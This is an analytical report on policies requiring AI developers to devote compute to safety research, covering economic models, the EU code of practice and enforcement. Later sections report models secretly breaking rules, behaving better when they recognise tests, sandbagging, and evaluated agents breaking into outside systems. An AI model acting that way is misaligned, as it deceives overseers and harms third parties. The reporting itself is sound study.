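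If a developer moved 14 units to safety research and wasted them, compute records would not reveal it. Only someone who understood the experiments could tell, so publishing the results would help by letting outside researchers read them. Publication would also make it less attractive to relabel capability research as safety research, because rivals could read the relabelled work, though the developer could choose research whose results its rivals had already worked out.

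### Redirecting resources only when a threshold is crossed

Instead of a standing minimum, the Institute for Progress proposes that policymakers first identify which kinds of automated AI research could pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move compute and staff out of the risky work. Those resources could go to running existing models for customers, building new applications, or doing research that makes further automation safer. That research could improve the models themselves or help society withstand their effects, for example through better defences against cyberattacks.

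A requirement that applies only above a threshold suits people who disagree about how fast AI will improve. Someone who expects slow progress can accept it because they think no company will reach the threshold soon, and someone who expects fast progress gets a commitment to act. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, say they are not certain that slowing AI would do more good than harm, partly because governments may regulate badly. They want any measure to do little harm if the danger proves small, and to avoid creating a regulatory body that someone is likely to misuse.

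The plan does not yet specify the thresholds, and it leaves open whether the government should influence where the freed resources go. Someone would also have to detect when a company's internal research had crossed a threshold, and Fist and colleagues acknowledge that much of the best information about automated research stays within companies. They want Congress to require companies to disclose how they manage the risks of automated research, but they oppose legally requiring them to disclose how far the automation has progressed. They rely on companies to share that voluntarily, although a company close to a threshold would have a reason to share less.

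The AI Futures Project sees a danger in waiting for a milestone before imposing rules. Officials may change their minds, or they may agree that AI has reached the milestone only after it has passed more dangerous ones. Early rules also give auditors practice. Its authors disagree about whether to slow AI sharply today, but they all support doing so around the Automated Coder milestone. Their position on when to impose the strictest measures is therefore closer to a conditional plan than their percentages suggest. They differ more from such a plan in wanting to test a mandatory share now and to rely on legal minimums rather than incentives.

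Governor Newsom's November recommendations include a possible cap on risky research, rather than a minimum share for safety research. According to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, a supporter's account, companies would report every quarter how they divide their compute, including how much goes to AI systems doing AI research. The state could cap that share if it judged the risk unacceptable. A company could obey the cap without doing more safety research, by giving the compute to customers or to projects that people run. The quarterly reports would still provide much of the information needed for a minimum safety share.

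Wiblin warns that lawmakers must define AI research so that companies cannot avoid the cap by relabeling their work. He also notes that Xavier Becerra, the incoming governor, did not mention the cap when he welcomed the report. A law passed in 2027 would not take effect until January 2028, unless lawmakers passed it in a special session or as an urgent measure by a two-thirds vote. The same timetable would apply to Becker's bill.

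### Paying companies to do more

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed in 2025 that the government pay for part of the research instead of requiring it. Axios reported that the group wanted Republicans in Congress to include a 25 percent tax credit for AI security research and responsible development in that year's budget package. To qualify, a company would have to spend more than it had the year before on AI security research, covering subjects such as bias, attacks, privacy and transparency, and publish its findings. The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service would administer the credit and could consult the federal standards institute and the consumer protection agency. Republicans had almost no interest in new AI rules, so a financial incentive was more likely to pass. Congress does not appear to have adopted the credit.

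The cost depends on whether the credit would apply to all qualifying spending or only to the increase, which Axios left unclear. If a company spent $100 million last year and spends $101 million this year, a credit on the whole amount would pay it $25.25 million for $1 million of extra research, and it could collect that by relabelling $1 million of existing work. A credit on the increase would pay $250,000, which costs the government little but gives the company a weak incentive. Comparing each year only with the one before would also encourage a company to alternate between high and low spending and collect the credit in the high years.

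Unlike a floor, a tax credit doesn't force any company to buy research it thinks useless, and it pays careful companies for doing more. But the companies least interested in safety can ignore it, and a company without taxable profits would gain nothing at first unless Congress paid the credit in cash. When chips are scarce, moving 14 units to safety also slows progress on a developer's next model, and a refund of a quarter of the bill may not make up for that.

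## Economic models of a minimum safety requirement

A developer that has to do more safety work may raise its prices, leave some of the work to other companies or fall behind a rival, and those companies will react. Several researchers have modeled these reactions with game theory. They specify what each company gains and loses, find each one's best choice given what the others do, then add a rule and compare the outcomes. The results depend heavily on the assumptions and sometimes conflict, but the conflicts help identify facts that a lawmaker would need.

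### A weak floor on the wrong company

Many AI products pass through two companies. One trains a general-purpose model, and another adapts it for a particular job, such as medical screening. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study what happens when a regulator sets a minimum level of safety for the maker, the adapter or both. The game runs in this order:

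1. The regulator announces the minimum levels.
2. The two companies agree how to split the revenue.
3. The maker builds the model up to a safety level β₀.
4. The adapter raises the level to β₁ and sells the product.

In the simplest version, buyers care only about safety, so revenue is *r*β₁, and each company's cost grows with the square of the safety it adds. If the maker receives a share δ of the revenue, the profits are:

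- maker: δ*r*β₁ − *c*₀β₀²
- adapter: (1 − δ)*r*β₁ − *c*₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Suppose *r*, *c*₀ and *c*₁ all equal one and the companies split the revenue evenly. Without regulation, the maker builds to 0.25 and the adapter adds another 0.25, so the product reaches 0.5. Each company earns 0.1875.

Suppose the regulator requires the adapter to reach a safety level of 0.49, slightly below what the two companies already achieve. The maker can then do no safety work, because it knows the adapter must reach 0.49 regardless. The adapter pays for all the safety work and keeps a profit of about 0.005, which is still better than dropping the product. The maker's revenue barely falls and its costs disappear, so its profit rises to 0.245. The product is slightly less safe than it was without the rule.

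A weaker floor can do more damage. In this example the maker prefers to invest nothing whenever the floor is above 0.375, so a floor of 0.38 would cut final safety by almost a quarter. Below 0.375 the maker returns to its usual investment, because a product that barely complied would earn it too little. Laufer and colleagues prove that, for any revenue split that gives both companies a share, some weak floor on the adapter alone lowers safety. The range of harmful floors is wider when the maker takes more of the revenue.

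Floors on both companies can instead raise both safety and earnings. If the maker has to reach 0.5 and the adapter has to reach 1, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25, more than it earned without regulation. A private promise could not have achieved this, because once the maker had invested, the adapter would have earned more by adding 0.25 than by adding the promised 0.5. The law makes the promise binding, which may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

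Laufer and colleagues also modeled buyers who care about performance, and solved nearly 50,000 versions of the game by computer. The harmful floors were again just below the unregulated level of safety and mostly applied to the adapter. When only the adapter faced a floor, the maker invested in performance and left safety to the adapter.

The laws and proposals described so far mostly bind the maker, so this warning applies more directly to rules on particular uses of AI. It also depends on the law setting the safety level of the finished product, which forces the adapter to fill any gap the maker leaves. If the law set the adapter's spending instead, neglect by the maker would make the product less safe and reduce the maker's own revenue, so in the same equations the maker would keep investing 0.25. A spending floor therefore avoids the problem, as long as the money buys real safety work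 and the adapter doesn't just relabel what it already does.

### Moving the work up the supply chain

Tsoy adds competition between the firms that buy access to a model. The provider first chooses how much safety training to do. Each firm then negotiates its access fee, decides on safety training of its own and competes for customers. The firms pay for accidents, such as a chatbot giving a traveller bad legal advice. A firm's cost for each unit it sells is

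*a* + *b* / (*k* + *n*^ρ)^β

Here *n* is the provider's safety data and *k* is the firm's own. The exponent ρ lies between zero and one because general data helps less with a firm's particular task, and *b* and β describe how expensive accidents are and how quickly more data reduces them. Each firm's target is the point where more data would cost more than it saves. The firm collects only as much data as it needs to reach that target after counting the provider's.

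This matters a great deal for a minimum on the provider. Suppose twenty firms each have a target of 10, ρ is one half, data costs the same for everyone, and the provider captures half of the firms' gains through its fees. Without a minimum, the provider supplies 25 units of data under Tsoy's formulas, which are worth 5 to each firm. The table shows what happens as an auditor enforces higher minimums.

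| Minimum for the provider | What that is worth to each firm | Data each firm adds | Safety level of the products | Data collected by everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (it collects 25) | 5 | 5 | 10 | 125 |
| 49 | 7 | 3 | 10 | 109 |
| 100 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 144 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 144 |

A minimum of up to 100 leaves the products as safe as before. The provider does more of the safety work and the firms do less, which saves the industry money because each unit of the provider's data serves twenty firms. A higher minimum makes the products safer, but Tsoy warns that a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market.

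The row for 49 also shows why the companies do not reach the cheaper arrangement themselves. The provider spends 24 units more and recovers 20 in higher fees, so it loses 4. The firms save 40 and pay 20 more in fees, so they gain 20. Together they could cover the provider's loss, but each firm negotiates alone, and no firm wants to pay for a benefit that goes mostly to its competitors. Tsoy calls this a collective-action problem and suggests a second remedy, a subsidy to the provider that the government could partly fund by taxing the industry.

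Tsoy finds that a floor does not backfire, even when it applies to the firms that buy access. A floor below their target changes nothing, and a higher one raises their investment without reducing the provider's. Tsoy attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues to the simpler costs in their model and its lack of competition between the firms that adapt the AI. Another reason seems to be that Tsoy's firms already make up for whatever the provider leaves out, because they pay for the accidents, so a floor gives the provider no new reason to cut back.

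The model assumes identical firms and perfect enforcement, but its most important limitation for frontier developers is that it excludes catastrophic risks. A travel agency can train its chatbot to stop giving legal advice, but it can do little to stop the underlying model from helping another of the developer's customers make a biological weapon, and it wouldn't bear the cost of an attack. If no downstream firm would make up for a developer's missing safety work, even a low minimum requirement on the developer should improve safety, because it wouldn't replace work by other firms.

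### Spillovers between rivals and fixed costs

Safety work also benefits rival developers, for example through a shared reputation, as the 2025 paper on regulation by insurance describes. That alone would lead a developer to do somewhat too little safety work. If the work also has a high fixed cost, the developer may not start at all.

Suppose a reliable test for help with biological weapons costs 10 to build and is worth 4 to each of five developers. The test is worth 20 to the industry, but no developer will build it alone. A spending floor would make each developer spend money, but all five might build much the same test, spending 50 in total for the same benefit of 20.

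A percentage floor also suits this kind of work poorly when developers differ in size. A 20 percent floor requires a developer with a research budget of 30 to spend 6, which isn't enough to buy the test, even though its models may be just as dangerous. A developer with a budget of 1,000 must spend 200, though it may already have the test. Shared funding or a rule that developers publish what they build would work better. The AI Futures Project's plan includes versions of both. This argument supports requiring developers to put money toward safety more than requiring each one to spend that money in its own laboratory.

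### When dearer compute makes AI safer

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers that are racing each other. Each buys compute at a price *r* and divides it between performance and safety. Its chance of winning is its share of the total performance of all the developers. The winner receives a prize if nobody causes a disaster, and everyone loses if somebody does. Performance and safety depend on compute in this way:

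- performance: *p* = *B* × (performance compute)^β
- safety: *s* = *A* × (safety compute)^α × *p*^(−θ)

The level of safety, *s*, is the odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster. The exponent θ measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as it gets more capable. If θ is zero, a more capable system is no harder to make safe.

Jensen and colleagues find that when developers are identical, a higher price for compute makes a disaster less likely if θ is greater than α/β, and more likely if θ is smaller. Suppose, for example, that α and β are both one half, so the threshold is θ = 1, and that cheaper compute lets every developer use four times as much for each purpose. If θ is zero, the odds of avoiding a disaster double. If θ is 2, they halve, because performance has grown faster than the ability to control it. When θ is 2, a tax on chips would therefore improve safety and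 a general subsidy would reduce it.

The researchers also found that a large enough subsidy to one developer makes disaster as unlikely as the government wants, because that developer gets so far ahead that it can concentrate on safety. A smaller subsidy can make disaster more likely by intensifying the race. Even subsidising a developer that takes safety somewhat more seriously than its rivals often reduces safety, although subsidising one that takes it much more seriously usually improves it.

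Their model has no minimum share, but its equations can be used to work out how one would perform as compute gets cheaper. If θ is 2 and developers keep dividing their compute in the same proportions, the odds of avoiding a disaster halve every time compute quadruples. To hold the odds steady, safety compute would have to grow with the square of performance compute. A developer that used 50 units for performance and 5 for safety would need 80 for safety when it used 200 for performance, and 1,280 when it used 800. Safety's share of the two would rise from 9 percent to 29 percent and then 62 percent.

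If θ is below 1, a constant share is enough to make systems safer as compute grows, and the law could even let the share fall. A lawmaker who picks a percentage is making an assumption about θ, perhaps without realising it. Jensen and colleagues cite many experiments on how performance grows with compute, but far fewer on how safety does.

The model assumes that developers choose once, cannot leave the race and know one another's costs and abilities, which limits the result. The condition on θ rests on numerical solutions and a scaling argument rather than a full proof.

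### Dividing compute between research, safety and customers

Gan models one developer and a regulator over the period in which AI goes from writing software as well as human engineers to outperforming top experts. At full speed this takes 18 months, and the developer gives 50 percent of its compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. The regulator may raise the safety share, but only if customers lose no more than a limited amount of service and no capability arrives more than 12 months late.

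The danger in the model is that people permanently lose control of AI. In each month, its probability is roughly

(danger from having a model this capable + danger from making it more capable) × e^(−*S*)

where *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding about 0.7 to *S* halves all later danger, so knowledge gained early protects every month that follows. Gan assumes that half of the usual learning would happen without any dedicated compute and that the other half has diminishing returns. Nearly tripling the safety share, from 5 to 14.8 percent, speeds up learning by only about 36 percent.

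In the main comparison, customers lose service worth 11.5 percent of what they would have received over the 18 months, or about two months' worth. Capability research keeps its 50 percent share. The developer can spread the extra safety compute evenly or use more of it at the start, and customers lose the same total amount either way.

| Rule | Safety's share of compute | Modelled risk of catastrophe |
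|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5% throughout | 75% |
| Constant share | 14.8% throughout | 57.7% |
| Two stages | 25.8% at first, then 5% | 52.1% |
| Twelve stages | More than a third at first, falling to 5% by the halfway point | 51.0% |

These percentages come from a scenario and don't estimate the real risk. Gan took the 75 percent from an example by the AI Futures Project and set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the risk to 40 percent, another figure from that example. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead, the constant share lowers it to about 16 percent and the twelve-stage rule to about 14 percent. The ranking of the rules stays the same, but a reader who doubts the inputs has no reason to trust the risk levels.

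Early spending works better partly because customers lose less when safety takes a larger share of compute while the developer has fewer chips and its models are less useful. Waiting would be worthwhile only if the productivity of safety research grew by more than 5.5 percent a month, which might happen if AI systems that do safety research improved quickly enough. The case for starting early also assumes that the speed of learning depends on safety's share of compute and not on the number of chips. If more chips also meant faster learning, one reason for starting early would disappear.

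### Whether customers or capability research should pay

The AI Futures Project would take most of the compute for safety from capability research rather than from customers. Gan finds that this is sometimes, but not always, the cheaper choice. Moving a unit of compute to safety from capability research lowers the danger about 25 percent more than moving it from customers, because slower progress also gives safety knowledge more time to build up. But each percentage point taken from research delays the end of the period by about three days, and customers wait longer for the best models.

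The loss from that delay depends on how much research compute can go to customers when the period ends. If all of it can move at once, customers' share jumps from 45 to 95 percent, so every month of delay causes a large loss and the compute for extra safety should come from customers' share. If none of it can, because chips installed for training do not suit customers' work, delay causes little loss and some of the compute should come from research as well. In that case, the best constant rule cuts research to about 41 percent, leaves customers at 45 percent and lowers the modelled risk to 54.8 percent. The dividing line between the two cases is a customer share of 63.5 percent after the period ends.

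That threshold is sensitive to research's initial share of compute and to how quickly extra service loses value to customers. If research starts with more than about 64 percent of compute, the burden should fall on research in every case. Gan reads Anthropic's 2026 accounts as probably putting it above that share, but the accounts count free users and internal use separately from paying customers, so the true research share may be lower. If the value of extra service falls faster than in the baseline, the threshold exceeds 100 percent and the burden should fall on research whatever happens to its chips. If it falls more slowly, the burden should fall on customers even when they could never use the freed compute. Gan presents this rate as a choice about how to value services, not as an estimate.

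The larger the sacrifice, the more consistently it is better to take compute from research. As customers keep less compute, each further unit they lose is worth more to them. Once they have given up about 30 percent of their service, taking compute from research loses less value than taking more from customers, even if customers could use all of that compute later.

Slowing capability research is a good way to reduce danger only if safety research works. Part of the danger in the economic model comes from each month that a powerful AI model is in use, and slower progress means more of those months. If safety research produced no useful results, a developer that slowed its capability research would increase the total danger. Gan calculates that taking compute from research is the more protective choice only when safety research is at least about a sixth as productive as in the baseline.

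### Fixing a share before knowing how safety research works

A law would have to set its minimum before anyone knows how productive safety research is. Gan models 13 versions of how safety research might work and looks for the constant split between safety and capability work that performs best across all of them. Gan measures performance by regret, the difference in risk between the chosen split and the best split a regulator could have picked with full knowledge. In the ten versions where safety work does not speed up capability, the regret is at most 0.15 percentage points.

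The regret reaches 5.9 points in the versions of the model where safety work speeds up capability. In these versions, a unit of compute spent on safety advances capability as much as 0.2 units of capability research would. Better models then arrive sooner, and customers lose less service than the regulator expected. The regulator could have required much more safety for the same loss of service, but a fixed rule does not adjust to the faster progress.

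The regret measures how far the fixed split falls short of the best one available, not the level of risk. When the only change from the baseline is that safety work also advances capability, the modelled risk under the fixed split rises only from 58.1 to 58.7 percent. The floor protects about as well as before, but a better-informed regulator could have set it higher. Risk can also be high when regret is low. If safety research is a quarter as productive as in the baseline, the risk is about 98 percent at full speed and 97 percent under the fixed split. The split is still close to the best one available, but it barely reduces the risk.

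The overlap in Gan's model is also more benign than the kind that worries auditors. In the model, the regulator can see exactly how the developer uses its compute, the developer has no aims of its own, and nobody relabels capability research as safety research. If a developer did, the legal share would no longer reflect actual safety work, and the regret would come with a real increase in danger.

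### Fixed and adjustable floors

The models give several reasons to doubt a fixed percentage, but they differ on whether it should rise or fall. If θ is high, the model by Jensen and colleagues implies a safety share that rises as systems improve. In Gan's baseline, the share should start high and then fall. The difference comes from how each model treats what researchers have already learned. Jensen and colleagues include no stock of knowledge, so a developer has to spend again to make a more capable system safe. In Gan's baseline, safety knowledge never depreciates. Real safety work probably includes both kinds, since a method for monitoring AI agents may carry over to the next AI model, while tests of a particular model's safeguards may not.

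An adjustable floor can be designed to limit officials' discretion. The two-stage rule in the table changes only once, at a capability milestone that a law could name in advance, and it achieves about five-sixths of the improvement that twelve stages make over a constant share. Developers could plan for the change, and lobbyists would have less to argue about each year. Someone would still have to certify that a model had reached the milestone, and because the safety share falls at that point under this schedule, a developer would benefit from claiming to have reached it before it had.

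The level of the minimum matters as much as its timing. In the supply-chain models, a minimum slightly below what companies already do is useless at best, and one slightly above it may only change who does the work. Lawmakers therefore need to know how much developers do now. The AI Futures Project suggests starting at 5 percent, barely above the roughly 4 percent that Anthropic seems to have used for safety in the one week for which it has published figures. A 5 percent minimum would therefore be a better test of auditing than of safety research.

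None of the models can determine how high the minimum should be, because several of the quantities it depends on have no good measurements. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how quickly safety becomes harder as AI models improve, how much safety knowledge carries over to stronger models, or how much safety work speeds up capability. Gan lists four things that a test of the model would have to track: compute used for research, customers' use and any idle capacity, progress in capability, and how much particular safety work reduces the assessed danger. Developers could count the compute and idle chips from their own records, and they already track progress in capability. The effect on danger is much harder to measure, and a regulator with the power to adjust the minimum would need that measurement most.

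## Named risks and adequate resources in the European Union's code of practice

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to evaluate their most capable models with state-of-the-art methods, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents, and maintain adequate cybersecurity. A systemic risk is, roughly, one that comes from the most advanced models and could spread widely enough to harm public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The article does not list these risks or specify how much testing is enough.

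Independent experts wrote a code of practice for the European Commission, the EU's executive, detailing how developers can comply with the AI Act. In its safety and security chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025) sets out ten commitments for developers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, although following it is not conclusive proof. The chapter does not require developers to spend a set share on safety, such as the one-third that Bengio called for in 2023.

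### What every signatory must assess

Every signatory has to assess its most capable models for four risks:

- **Weapons:** the model could make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents much easier to cause, or much worse.
- **Loss of control:** people could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model, for example because it deceives them, copies itself or builds other AI systems on its own.
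- **Cyber offence:** the model could enable sophisticated attacks on a large scale, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model could help someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make important decisions.

A signatory cannot leave out a risk on this list because it considers that risk remote. This rule would have barred one developer from omitting persuasion without explanation, for which graders gave its framework a zero. The list still reflects a choice, since according to Kodama and Chen, California's SB 53 leaves out manipulation and includes crimes that an AI system commits on its own, such as extortion and theft.

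For each of the four risks, the developer must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that its model has not reached. It must describe the safeguards it would need at each tier, and it may proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable. The code therefore specifies which risks to assess but lets the developer set the tiers and decide how much risk is acceptable.

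A developer must complete a full assessment before putting a model on the market. Between full assessments, it runs lighter tests at points it chooses in advance, such as when training reaches a certain amount of compute. If it changes a released model in a way that undermines its earlier conclusions, it must complete a new assessment before releasing the change. It must also send the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months. The exceptions are when nothing has changed, a better model is due in less than a month, or the model is comparable to one already judged safe.

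Independent evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. A developer can go without them if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified, but it must then account for the extra uncertainty. It can also skip independent testing for a particular risk if the new model scores no higher than an accepted one on light benchmarks and there is no other reason to expect more danger. Many minor updates could presumably qualify. After release, the developer must give outside researchers free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards, and normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

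### What counts as adequate

The chapter comes closest to a spending rule in its list of what evaluation teams need, though the list gives no figures. Developers must provide "adequate compute budgets, including to allow for sufficiently long model evaluation runs", together with "adequate staffing" and "adequate engineering budgets and support". Another measure, also without figures, requires a company's management bodies to oversee the staff, money, information and compute allocated to managing risk, in amounts "appropriate for the systemic risks".

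Time is a partial exception. Evaluators need enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests, and the code states that "a period of at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks". The code introduces this figure with "For example", so it is closer to strong guidance than to a legal minimum.

| Subject | What the code specifies | What it leaves to judgement |
|---|---|---|
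| Risks | Four for every covered model | Which other risks are systemic |
| Timing | Full assessment before release, then regular updates | When to run lighter tests |
| Outside evaluators | Required, with two exceptions | Who is qualified, and how many to give access after release |
| Time | 20 business days, as an example | How long harder tests need |
| Staff, compute and money | The kinds of resource | The amounts |
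| Methods | At least "state of the art" | Which tests to run |
| Acceptable risk | Measurable tiers for the four risks | Where each tier begins and what is acceptable |

The glossary defines "state of the art" as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Best practice is whatever the developers of these models accept as the best way to assess and reduce risk. The companies under the rule therefore strongly influence the baseline, and if they all tested less, it could fall. Research by universities and government institutes can still raise the standard.

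How much compute is adequate depends on how rare a behavior the evaluator is trying to detect. If a model does something dangerous once in every 100 runs, about 300 runs give a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. If it does so once in every 1,000 runs, the evaluator needs about 3,000 runs for the same chance, and stopping at 300 would leave a 74 percent chance of missing it. An evaluator could describe either number of runs as adequate.

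The chapter is much more precise about attackers. Developers must protect their models against, among others, a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. The drafters did not include a similar benchmark for evaluators, such as a team of a certain size working for a certain time, though one seems feasible.

The AI Office has some means of judging whether a developer's resources are adequate. Each developer must report the access and resources it gave its internal and external evaluators, and include at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. Five samples would have only about a 5 percent chance of showing a behaviour that appears in one run in 100, but the Office can ask for more. The public normally gets a summary at most, so outsiders cannot compare developers' efforts.

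### Who signed

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, listed 21 signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said in July 2025 that other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation, and it called the copyright rules an overreach. Meta did not sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond what the Act required. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are also absent from the list.

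A company that refuses to sign the code still has to obey the Act. According to the Commission guidelines that Kodama and Chen quote, it should explain how its own measures meet the legal duties, for example by comparing them with the code, and it may face more requests for information and model access. Refusing therefore gives a company more freedom over its methods but probably draws more attention from the regulator. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

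### Which dangers have usable tests

Biology has some of the most developed tests, but a high score may indicate little about the actual danger. In the Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in 2025, expert virologists averaged 22.1 percent on questions matched to their specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8 percent. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted tasks in a real laboratory that resemble the steps of making a virus. Of those who could use AI models, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6 percent of those who had only the internet, a difference too small to be meaningful.

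Newer models may help more than the ones in that trial. But the trial ran from June to August 2025, well over 20 business days, and a developer that releases a model every few months could hardly repeat it each time. The tests that best measure the danger are too slow for the release schedule, so developers rely on faster tests of knowledge.

Cyber offence is easier to test because a computer can check whether an attack worked. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, solved 35.9 percent of the hacking challenges in the Cybench test when it had ten attempts at each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5 percent seven months later. The measurement is reliable, but scores can quickly get too close to the maximum for a test to measure further progress.

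Researchers can also measure persuasion, though it takes many participants. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people and found that extra training could make a model up to 51 percent more persuasive, and that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. This is good evidence of how far a conversation shifts someone's opinion, but weaker evidence about a coordinated campaign to manipulate a country. The code does not specify how large a shift would make the risk unacceptable.

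Nobody can safely stage a full loss of control, so researchers look for behaviour that might lead to one. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) measured how often models secretly broke rules or hid what they were doing. Training reduced the rate in o3 from 13 percent to 0.4 percent across the test scenarios. However, the models sometimes reasoned that they were being tested and misbehaved less when they did, so part of the improvement may come from better recognition of tests.

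### When a model outgrows a test or recognises it

A capability test can rule out a danger only if the model fails it. If the model passes, the developer can look for a harder test, or assume the danger is real and add safeguards. Anthropic took the second approach in May 2025, releasing Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could no longer rule out that the model would give meaningful help with weapons.

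The code handles saturated tests fairly well because it names risks without prescribing tests, unlike REACH, the EU's chemicals law, which prescribes particular studies. A signatory must update its report when better methods appear or when something undermines older test results. It must also allow a safety margin in case its tests fail to draw out everything a model can do. But the duty to use state-of-the-art tests does not ensure that a good test exists. If the best available test is saturated, a developer could run it, meet the standard and learn nothing, unless the AI Office insists that the developer treat the danger as present.

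A model's recognition that it is being tested is harder to deal with because it can distort a test without an obvious sign. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and the human comparison group 0.92. Models did better on transcripts of AI agents at work, which matter most for cyber offence and loss of control.

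Suppose a model would misbehave in 10 percent of real situations but recognises 80 percent of tests and behaves well in those. An evaluator would measure a rate of 2 percent. If a later version recognised 95 percent of tests, the measured rate would fall to 0.5 percent, and the developer could report this as progress even though the model would behave no differently in use.

The code requires evaluators to use methods that minimise deception, including sandbagging, during tests, and mentions adjusting tools, compute and training as ways to do this. These methods help most when a model is hiding an ability, since extra training can often bring it out. They help less in testing how a model chooses to behave, because that needs a test the model cannot distinguish from real use.

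### Dangers outside the list

Signatories must also look for systemic risks beyond the four named ones, starting from broad categories such as public health and fundamental rights. They have to consider examples such as major accidents, loss of privacy, concentration of power, child sexual abuse material and harm to animals. The developer then decides whether each risk is systemic. In March 2025, members of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act objected to a draft that made it voluntary to assess several risks to rights and democracy. The final version restored a duty to look for such risks but still leaves much of the judgment to the developer.

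In early 2026, the EU had to respond to a danger outside the code's four named risks. Users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, had produced manipulated sexual images that appeared on the platform X, including possible child sexual abuse material. In January the Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Lawmakers then added a ban on AI systems that generate such material, which applies from 2 December 2026. The case does not prove that the code failed, because the Commission could not yet enforce the Act's rules on models. The EU could use other laws in this case, but it may not have one ready for a new kind of danger from AI agents.

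### Tests that reached real systems

In 2026, several tests of dangerous abilities caused the kind of incident they were meant to help prevent. In July, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face. METR, an AI evaluation nonprofit, later found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation scored them. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during evaluations. In September, Google reported that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, after guessing credentials that it took to be part of the exercise (Soares 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

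Many features of a rigorous test also make an accident more likely. Under the code, evaluators should have access to versions of the model with few safeguards, run many copies in parallel for long periods, and give the model tools as good as a real attacker's. As models approach the maximum score on simple tests, evaluators need more realistic ones, which make it harder for a model to tell a practice target from a real one. The chapter mentions sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) as a way to stop a model from copying itself out of the company. It does not appear to set a separate standard for keeping a cyber evaluation away from other people's computers.

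A law that doubled the required amount of cyber testing without improving containment could therefore double the opportunities for such accidents. That is a good reason to count containment as part of the cost of testing, but not to test less, because customers would then receive models whose abilities the developer had not examined.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test models itself, require developers to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model. The Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, in force since 10 August, sets out how the Commission gets access to a model, appoints independent experts and conducts proceedings that can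 lead to a fine.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August and notes that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One went to developers of advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data.

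*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both received requests about the summer's incidents. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, adds that both had already handed over documents voluntarily, which the AI Office found insufficient. The Commission has not publicly named the recipients. According to Soares, it has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report about an incident in May, when OpenAI's models left their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages.

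The Commission's legal power over such incidents is uncertain. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, argue that current rules leave people "unprotected" during testing. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, replied that the Commission can act from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that experts have not reached a consensus, partly because the Act regulates products and these models were not yet products. Signatories are less able to dispute the Commission's power during testing, since they agreed to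 manage risks during development too.

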